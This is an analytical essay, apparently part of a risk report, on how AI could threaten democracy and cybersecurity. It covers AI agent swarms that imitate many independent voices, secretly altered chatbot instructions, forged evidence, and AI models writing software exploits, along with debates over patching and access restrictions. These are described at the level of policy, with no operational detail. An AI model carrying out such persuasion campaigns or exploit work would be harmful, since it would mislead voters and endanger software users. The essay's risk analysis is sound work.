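*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes swarms of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, adapt to people's reactions and work across several platforms with little human supervision. They could join many separate communities, adopt each one's way of speaking, and introduce the same claim in different words, so that independent people would appear to have reached the same conclusion. This might influence even people who never read a long argument, because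 they take cues from what others seem to believe. Older bots were easier to detect because they posted similar text at similar times.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and their main historical example suggests that reaching a wide audience is hard. During the Russian troll operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes some of the limits human operators faced, because it can run more accounts and adjust messages faster.

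Romania's 2024 presidential election is the closest example of such a campaign overturning an election. Călin Georgescu, a nationalist whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round in November with 23% of the vote. Romanian intelligence services then reported that about 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. They also reported more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems, but a recount confirmed the result. The Constitutional Court still annulled the election two days before the run-off.

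The authorities never showed how many votes the accounts had changed, so the case is better evidence that suspected manipulation can stop an election than that manipulation can win one. Reporters at the Romanian news site Snoop found that one of the governing parties had paid for part of the TikTok campaign, apparently without meaning to help Georgescu. When Romania held the election again in May 2025, without Georgescu, another nationalist won 41% in the first round before losing the run-off, which suggests real demand for such a candidate.

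Fake accounts were common before the 2026 midterms, but few people saw their posts. Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting such accounts, examined about 274,000 posts on six races and judged one in nine inauthentic. Real users received 99.8% of the views on X, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). The fake posts that did reach many people had human help. Russian operatives posted two fake videos about a Senate candidate from an account with few followers, and about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings shared one of them. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that one of the videos had roughly 857,000 views within a day.

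### Why more falsehood may not matter

The sceptics' central argument is that misinformation was already plentiful. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) point out in *Misinformation reloaded?* that it was already cheap to make and free to read, yet the average internet user consumed very little of it. Most of it was consumed by a small, very active group who sought it out, often because they were strong partisans or distrusted institutions. Generative AI does not increase the number of such people or the number of posts anyone has time to read. It could make misinformation more appealing, but it could do the same for reliable news. Because people see so much more reliable news, Simon and colleagues estimate that the gain for misinformation would have to be 20 to 100 times larger to outweigh the gain for reliable news.

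*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that contact from American campaigns has, on average, no effect on whom people vote for in general elections. When researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, they found no effect on turnout or views of the candidates. According to *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely even tens of times more persuasive than an average one.

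The midterm results are hard to reconcile with the idea that generated content can decide any election. CNA reports that sponsors, mostly Republican, spent more than $187 million promoting nearly 300 AI-generated advertisements, up from about $50,000 in 2024. The Democrats won easily, and their winners included two candidates whom the advertisements had attacked. The advertisements may still have had some effect, since the Republicans might have lost by more without them.

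The sceptics are probably right about content that has to compete for attention, but their argument is weaker for chatbots that people choose to consult. A survey in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) found that one in five American voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. That is the share of voters a chatbot would need to reach to overturn a 2-point lead if it shifted support among them by 5 points. A hacker, company employee or owner who secretly changed a widely used chatbot's instructions would reach its existing users.

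This would still be difficult. Voters use several competing chatbots, and a chatbot that argued as openly as the ones in the experiments would soon attract complaints. A subtle bias would be harder to notice but probably less persuasive. Warnings also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with about 3,200 people, in which a short warning beforehand reduced the AI's effect by nearly half.

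The effects of persuasion fade, but an attacker can reduce this problem by acting in the last week before a vote. The sceptics acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media. A country with one dominant messaging app and few independent newspapers may be easier to manipulate.

### Loopholes as vulnerabilities

AI might also subvert a political system without deceiving voters. Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, argued in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center, that AI will find vulnerabilities in social, economic and political systems and exploit them at unprecedented speed and scale. On this view, a tax code resembles software because it is a long set of rules, some of which produce results that legislators never intended. A loophole is a flaw that people can exploit until the legislature fixes it.

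Schneier expects governments eventually to use the same AI to test laws before passing them. The dangerous period is before then, when capable AI can be used to exploit rules that were written without such testing. In *Exploring a World of AI Hackers* (2021), a shorter version, he worries about an AI that finds hundreds of tax loopholes at once and overwhelms the institutions responsible for closing them. He called this scenario science fiction, but "not stupid science fiction".

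Laws can contain exploitable flaws, as software can. After the 2020 election, lawyers working for Donald Trump argued that unclear wording in an 1887 law allowed the vice-president to reject electoral votes. The vice-president, Mike Pence, refused to try it, and Congress rewrote the law two years later. Unlike a software exploit, which a computer runs automatically, a legal exploit works only if officials and judges go along with it. A court can reject an interpretation that defeats a law's purpose.

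AI could help people look for loopholes in emergency powers or in the rules for certifying elections. Researchers could measure this by giving a model old versions of tax and election laws, with later commentary removed from its training data, and counting how many known loopholes it finds. This test would not show whether the model could get a court to accept them, which is harder.

### Lasting dictatorship

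Like a coup, a stolen election would probably be a global catastrophe only if the new regime lasted and controlled a major power. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed at least 15 million people, partly because local officials were afraid to tell the government the truth. Most dictatorships have not caused deaths on that scale, so ten million deaths under a lasting dictatorship are possible but not likely.

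The threshold of ten trillion dollars is easier to reach. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu et al., 2019) estimates that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% in the long run. If losing democracy had the opposite effect on the United States, which produces about $30 trillion a year, the loss would eventually reach $5 trillion a year, and two years at that level would meet the threshold. But the estimate comes mostly from poorer countries that became democracies, and the loss might be much smaller in a rich country that stops being a democracy.

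Manipulation mainly affects the first step, winning the election. To become a dictator, the winner would also have to subdue courts, journalists and later elections, which depends on whether officials and soldiers obey. A candidate whom hackers could help to win would already have nearly half the country's support, so the hacking would be only one cause of whatever followed. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a swarm could also do damage without anyone winning an election, by spreading doubts about courts and election officials until voters accepted "emergency" measures such as postponing a vote. A Romanian court did cancel an election, but the country voted again within six months.

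The clearest evidence for this route would be a country where investigators showed that manipulation changed more votes than the winning margin, and where the winner then abolished fair elections. No case is publicly known to meet both conditions. Platforms could help researchers measure how many votes manipulation changes by hiding suspected fake accounts from users in randomly chosen districts, so that researchers could compare the election results there with those in other districts.

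### War on forged evidence

In May 2017 hackers broke into Qatar's state news agency and published invented remarks by the country's ruler. Qatar denied them within hours. Less than two weeks later, Saudi Arabia and three other Arab states, which already had quarrels with Qatar, cut off relations and began a blockade that lasted more than three years. This is the best real example of a hack and fabricated content setting off an international crisis, although it did not lead to war.

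Exposing a forgery may not stop a government that already wants to go to war. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were fake. The United States invaded Iraq within two weeks. The American government had other reasons to invade and would probably have done so without the documents, so this case is weak evidence that a forgery can cause a war.

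Killing ten million people would probably take a war between major powers, and perhaps nuclear weapons. Those powers have satellites and intelligence services they can use to check a suspicious recording. A forgery would be most dangerous if leaders thought they had only minutes to act, or if hackers had also planted supporting evidence in the systems used to check it, as in the nuclear warning scenarios described earlier.

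Researchers could test this in wargames by showing experienced officials a forged order or recording, varying how much time they have to check it, and comparing their rate of escalation with that of a group that sees no forgery. If officials nearly always waited for confirmation, even under pressure, this route would look much less likely.

### Distrust in an emergency

Political manipulation could also make another disaster worse by reducing trust. A study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* (2022) found fewer COVID-19 infections where people trusted their government and one another. If trust caused the difference, raising trust in government everywhere to Denmark's level would have prevented about 13% of infections, and raising trust between people to Denmark's level would have prevented 40%. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020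 and 2021. If deaths rise in proportion to infections, changes in trust of that size would change the death toll by about two million to six million. In a deadlier pandemic, the difference could be more than ten million deaths.

The argument is weakest in assuming that fake accounts and forged videos can change trust that much. Countries with high trust also differ from others in wealth, corruption and many other ways that influence campaigns did not cause. There is better evidence for smaller effects. In a 2021 experiment with 8,000 people in Britain and the United States, misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines reduced the share who said they would definitely accept one by about 6 percentage points. Some governments are also willing to run such campaigns. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake accounts in the Philippines to discredit a Chinese vaccine during the pandemic.

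Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication scholar in Singapore, told CNA that a gradual loss of trust in institutions is a bigger threat than changed votes, and that election results can't measure this loss. The quiet midterms are therefore weak evidence about this danger. Simon and Altay warn that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy, so if surveys show falling trust, swarms may not be the cause.

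A longer experiment could separate the two. Platforms could remove suspected fake accounts from the feeds of randomly chosen users for a year or more, without telling them, and researchers could compare those users' trust in institutions with everyone else's. Testing whether the protected users were more likely to get vaccinated or obey an evacuation order would be even more useful. A large difference would mean that political manipulation can make other disasters much worse, even if it never changes an election result.

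## Does AI help defenders as much as attackers?

An AI model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that makes the software, which can then fix it. If AI helped defenders enough, the scenarios described so far could become less likely even as models got better at hacking. Researchers use the term *offence-defence balance* for whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more.

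In a 2019 paper, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe defined the balance between attack and defence as what a defender spends divided by the least an attacker would have to spend for a given chance of success. If a company spends $1 million on security and an attacker needs $50,000 to get in, the ratio is 20. A technology favours attackers if it raises the ratio.

A higher ratio doesn't always mean more attacks. Halstead and Righetti imagine AI making worms cheaper for leading states that don't want to release one, while also helping defenders fix flaws. The balance would shift towards attackers, but the risk would fall. The ratio also varies by target, since a gang attacking a hospital has a much easier task than a spy attacking an intelligence agency. It is also hard to measure, and Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that estimates of the cost of an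 offensive operation differ by a factor of a million.

### When both sides get better

Garfinkel and Dafoe were mainly interested in what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They argued that the extra effort often helps attackers at first and defenders later. A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has V flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability p, and the defender fixes everything it finds. If the two searches are independent, the number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is

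V × p × (1 − p)

Of 1,000 flaws, 90 are known only to the attacker when p is 10%, and 250 when p is 50%. The number falls back to 90 when p is 90%, and to about 10 when p is 99%. AI that raised p from 10% to 50% for both sides would therefore nearly triple the number known only to the attacker, and further progress would almost eliminate them. But one good flaw can be enough for a worm, so defenders might have to find very close to 100% of the flaws.

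Defenders can gain a lasting advantage only if software runs out of flaws to find. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) modelled the rate of discovery as falling over time in proportion to t^(−α), where a larger α means a faster decline. For simple automated tools, α was between 2 and 4, and the tools found almost nothing new after a few months. For people competing for rewards, α was about 0.4. At that value, ten times as much searching finds about four times as many flaws, and the total keeps growing without limit. Lohn and Jackson warned that more creative search tools could be counterproductive because they might keep finding new flaws for years.

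The 2026 figures show no sign of a limit yet. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October and nearly 1,100 in November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025.

The model also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar AI, they may find the same flaws, and each fix would then be more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker has found or would find. There is some evidence of such overlap. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to servers remotely, told users that other researchers had independently found several bugs that AI tools had already identified. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing receipts* lists 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Overlap helps defenders who patch quickly, but it also means that an attacker may well find any flaw not yet patched.

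The balance between attackers and defenders depends on more than finding flaws. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers choose whom to strike and when, and need to succeed only once, while defenders design their own networks, can monitor them and can recover after an attack. Lohn listed 44 ways in which AI might change this balance and concluded that it would not favour one side in every respect.

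Halstead and Righetti reach a more definite view by looking only at worms:

| Factor | Whom AI favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Unclear | Both sides can use AI |
| Overlap between the flaws each side finds | Unclear | Overlap helps defenders, but different models and methods may reduce it |
| Writing exploits | Attackers | They can attack sooner |
| Writing patches | Defenders | They can respond sooner |
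| Installing patches | Attackers, for up to three months | AI does little to speed this up |
| Testing software before release | Defenders, later | Better-tested software gradually replaces the old |
| Learning from major attacks | Defenders, later | Attacks persuade people to improve security |

### From discovery to installation

The timing in the table follows from what happens to a single flaw. Someone finds it, the software's maker writes a patch, and owners install it. Meanwhile, attackers try to write an exploit. They can often start from the patch, because the changed code shows where the flaw was.

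AI has made this last step much faster. Halstead and Righetti report a test in which Claude Mythos wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws. It produced the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. Writing such an exploit used to take days or weeks.

AI can also write patches faster, but this helps less. In Lohn and Jackson's data, 78% of patches already existed when the flaw became public, so writing patches faster could shorten the wait only for the other 22%. They concluded that automating exploits helps attackers more than automating patch-writing helps defenders. Installing patches faster could matter more than either.

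People used to install patches very slowly. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that only half of users had installed a patch after about 100 days. Halstead and Righetti lack good recent data, but they think it plausible that 90% of users of popular software now install a patch within two weeks to three months. Owners moved unusually fast in a 2021 emergency involving Microsoft's email servers, patching 80% of the servers within ten days.

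The next table shows how many machines would still be unpatched when an exploit appeared if owners installed the patch at a steady rate. The last column uses the 59 days between the patch's release and the WannaCry attack.

| Speed of installation | Exploit after 1 day | After 1 week | After 1 month | After 59 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half in 100 days | 99% | 95% | 81% | 66% |
| 90% in three months | 97% | 84% | 46% | 22% |
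| 90% in two weeks | 85% | 32% | under 1% | under 1% |

Owners who install patches quickly were almost safe when attackers needed a month, but if attackers need only a day, 85% of these owners' machines are still exposed. AI therefore removes much of the protection people gained by improving their patching habits after 2017.

A worm can spread even when most machines are immune. In the earlier example of a worm as fast as WannaCry, the outbreak died out once 93% of machines were immune. At the two patch installation speeds that Halstead and Righetti consider plausible today, reaching 93% would take about 16 or 104 days. This is close to their own conclusion that new AI models would increase the risk from worms for between two weeks and three months, unless governments or companies act to speed up installation.

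A Linux flaw fixed in October 2026 shows how the delay arises. According to Hackaday's column of 6 November, the flaw dated back to a 2016 release, and an attacker could exploit it remotely without logging in. An Anthropic researcher reported it, and Claude wrote a working exploit that took full control of some servers. Linux's developers released a fix that changed four lines of code in mid-October, but on 31 October the makers of Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the most widely used versions of Linux, were still preparing their own updates. Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, found about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed and saw signs that other people were looking for them too. Nobody had reported a mass attack by early November.

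Defenders gain more from AI before software is released, when its flaws do not yet endanger users. Attackers never see the flaws that a company removes at this stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a US government contest in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 61%. Halstead and Righetti think the benefit would start to appear 6 to 12 months after a capable model becomes available, because Apple and Google release major new versions of their operating systems about once a year. Microsoft does so only about every three years.

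### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. Its limited release of Mythos in April 2026 began Project Glasswing, a programme with about 50 partner organisations that maintain important software. In the first month, these partners found the more than 10,000 serious flaws mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, including power, water and healthcare organisations.

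OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the scheme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. An OpenAI representative objected to "picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). But OpenAI also restricted access when its models improved, and in September it initially limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported.

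The best public data on fixes concern open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 such projects. Openwall (2026), a computer security site, recorded Anthropic's published totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
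| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog of unpatched ones tripled. Anthropic sent more than six new reports for every flaw that maintainers fixed. Its models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws by November, and outside experts had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

Software flaws are slow to fix because people have to do the work. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Companies fix their own code much faster. Customers of a commercial Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to wait for volunteer maintainers.

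Some of the backlog may not be real. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries among the 7,349 in Anthropic's public register, and could confirm only 217 fixes. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and judged that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

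Outside experts confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, which seems to conflict with Stenberg's experience. But more than 3,000 reports went directly to maintainers without outside review, often at the maintainers' request. The count of confirmed fixes is probably too low, because Anthropic keeps the details of many flaws secret until a disclosure period ends. This secrecy is also a reason for distrust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that outsiders could not examine the data.

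Most unpatched flaws may never be used in an attack. Of roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities that received an official identification number in 2026, the US government lists only about 200 as known to have been used in attacks, according to Hackaday. But the list omits flaws used only in attacks that nobody noticed, and attackers may have ignored most flaws because writing exploits took so much work. AI can now do that work cheaply. In October, OpenAI used an unreleased model to produce 948 working exploits for a standard Linux system at about $1,300 each, while a hacking contest has paid $20,000 for one of the same type. These exploits work only for someone who already has some access to the machine, but a worm could need one as part of a chain of exploits.

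### Machines that nobody updates

The optimistic argument depends on good software eventually replacing bad software. Many household devices never get an update, and some industrial controllers stay in use for decades. The unpatched share of these machines doesn't shrink towards zero, however long defenders wait. If people replace a tenth of such devices each year, half of today's devices will still be in use in five years.

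Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team that built the adaptive worm, told AFP in an interview published by The Standard that neglected machines used to be safer than their security warranted. Human attackers didn't have time to attack a coffee shop's computer or an old laptop in a basement, but an AI agent does, and it can use these machines to reach more valuable targets. Papernot also pointed out that patches can't fix some weaknesses, such as a reused password, because they aren't software bugs.

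### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, is a harder case. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each company's researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet services rely on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself rather than in one product's code. The companies gave no details and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

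The remedy is *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They rely on different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect the official US standards. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to these methods by mid-2027. An order earlier in the year had already brought the US government's deadline forward from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

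This is slower than an ordinary patch, partly because two computers must support the same method to communicate securely, so one owner often can't change alone. Some devices also have the old method built into their hardware. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the part of a device that checks whether its basic software is genuine may be impossible to update after purchase. This check matters in the worst case, where an attacker forges a maker's signature to disguise malware as an official update. Nobody has publicly said that the new weaknesses make such forgery possible.

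Replacing the cryptography also can't protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Patching an ordinary flaw at least stops future thefts of the same data.

The new methods may have weaknesses too. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Experts think the attack is very far from practical, and it is unrelated to the weaknesses announced in December. Several experts still recommend systems that can easily switch methods or that combine more than one.

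The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), is more hopeful. He argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing its cryptography and could test the replacements first. Some of that change has been quick. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* cites a Cloudflare estimate that post-quantum encryption already protects 73% of the human web traffic reaching its network. The change is likely to be slower for equipment such as pumping-station controllers, which usually don't update themselves as web browsers do.

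### Who should get the strongest models

Restricting access to capable models is the remedy that AI companies control most directly. Halstead and Righetti asked their survey respondents to compare three policies for a model that could help moderately skilled hackers make elite exploits:

- **Open release.** Anyone can download the model, and it has no safeguards.
- **Restricted access.** People can use the model only through the company, which trains it to refuse dangerous requests.
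- **A head start.** Four large software companies and three groups of vetted researchers get the full model four months before everyone else.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought the second and third policies would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm compared with open release. Participants disagreed widely about how much. Some thought safeguards would stop hobbyists but not states, which could bypass them or steal the model. Others doubted that four months was long enough, or thought the eventual open release would cancel most of the benefit.

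Glasswing's record supports the doubts about a four-month head start. Nearly seven months after it began, maintainers had fixed only an eighth of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. The head start in the survey would go mainly to large companies, which fix their own code faster, but their products also contain open-source code. The best argument for open release is that hospitals and volunteers without early access need protection too. That argument is weaker for owners who wouldn't install the resulting patches.

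Any head start is also temporary. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In August more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

A similar dispute has begun over cryptography research, which the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that the companies appeared to be continuing, arguing that a pause would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies have restricted access to their findings.

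### Fewer attacks or smaller ones

Restricting access to capable models would mostly make attacks rarer, because it would keep the models away from the largest and least cautious groups of attackers. It would do little to limit the damage from an attacker who gets one anyway.

Installing patches faster also makes attacks rarer, and it can stop a worm from spreading widely if enough owners patch before the exploit appears. The simplest way to speed up installation is to let machines update themselves, but this also lets one supplier's mistake spread as widely as CrowdStrike's did. Suppliers can reduce this danger by updating a small share of machines first and waiting to see whether anything breaks. The other machines stay unpatched during the wait, which is more dangerous now that an exploit may appear within a day.

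Many of the worst flaws, including the Linux one, come from programs that use memory they shouldn't. *Memory-safe* programming languages prevent most of these mistakes automatically, and Anthropic suggests using AI to rewrite old code in them. This would make elite exploits rarer, but it would not get rid of weak passwords or logic errors. In November, hackers were exploiting a mistake in how some copies of OpenSSH checked passwords, which a memory-safe language would probably not have prevented.

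Papernot wants governments to make AI companies report security incidents. Outside researchers now learn only what the companies choose to publish, so they start work on countermeasures late. Reports could make repeats of a new kind of attack less likely, though they can't stop the first one. Papernot also recommends creating an international body to set standards for training and containing new models, and testing those models without an internet connection. Offline testing would directly prevent accidents like those of July 2026.

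Separating networks does more to limit the worst case. If a company divides its network into ten equal, unconnected parts, a worm that enters one part can reach only a tenth of the machines, even if it uses a flaw the defenders don't know about. The NSA recommends isolating and monitoring systems when their owners can't quickly fix the cryptography. But separation makes remote work and maintenance harder, and it fails if the same infected update reaches every part.

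Dubber and Lazar recommend manual back-ups for infrastructure, so that people can keep essential services going without computers. If staff could still run the pumps and restart the power stations after a break-in, a month of disruption would be expensive rather than deadly, though the back-ups would not prevent the break-in itself. Companies would have to employ and train more people than they need on an ordinary day, which is hard to justify to shareholders until something goes wrong.

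Separation and manual back-ups seem the most valuable for reducing the risk of a global catastrophe, because they work even when defenders have underestimated the attackers' abilities. Restricted access and faster patching probably prevent more of the ordinary damage.

### How to tell who is winning

The number of flaws that people find each month is a poor guide, since it would rise at first whether defenders were winning or losing. It would be more useful to know how many remain. Researchers could estimate this by having two teams search the same program with different models and comparing their results. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m flaws appear on both lists, the total is roughly

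n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one team finds 200 flaws and the other 150. If 100 are the same, the program has about 300 flaws, and the teams have already found 250 of them. If only 10 are the same, it has about 3,000, most of them still undiscovered. The method underestimates the total if both models tend to miss the same flaws, so the teams should use models that are as different as possible. A falling estimate over several years would be good evidence that software can run out of flaws.

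Governments could also publish, for each serious flaw, the share of machines that owners had patched by the first attack. They would need separate figures for phones, servers, household devices and industrial equipment, because an average could hide a large group of machines that never get patched. The price of elite exploits, now in the millions of dollars, is another useful sign. A sharp fall would suggest that AI had made them easy to produce, unless buyers had lost interest.

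None of these figures would show how bad the worst attack could be. To find that out, hospitals, ports and power companies would have to switch off their networked computers in an exercise and measure how long they could keep working and how long they took to recover. The results would be useful even if nobody knew how good the attackers' AI was.
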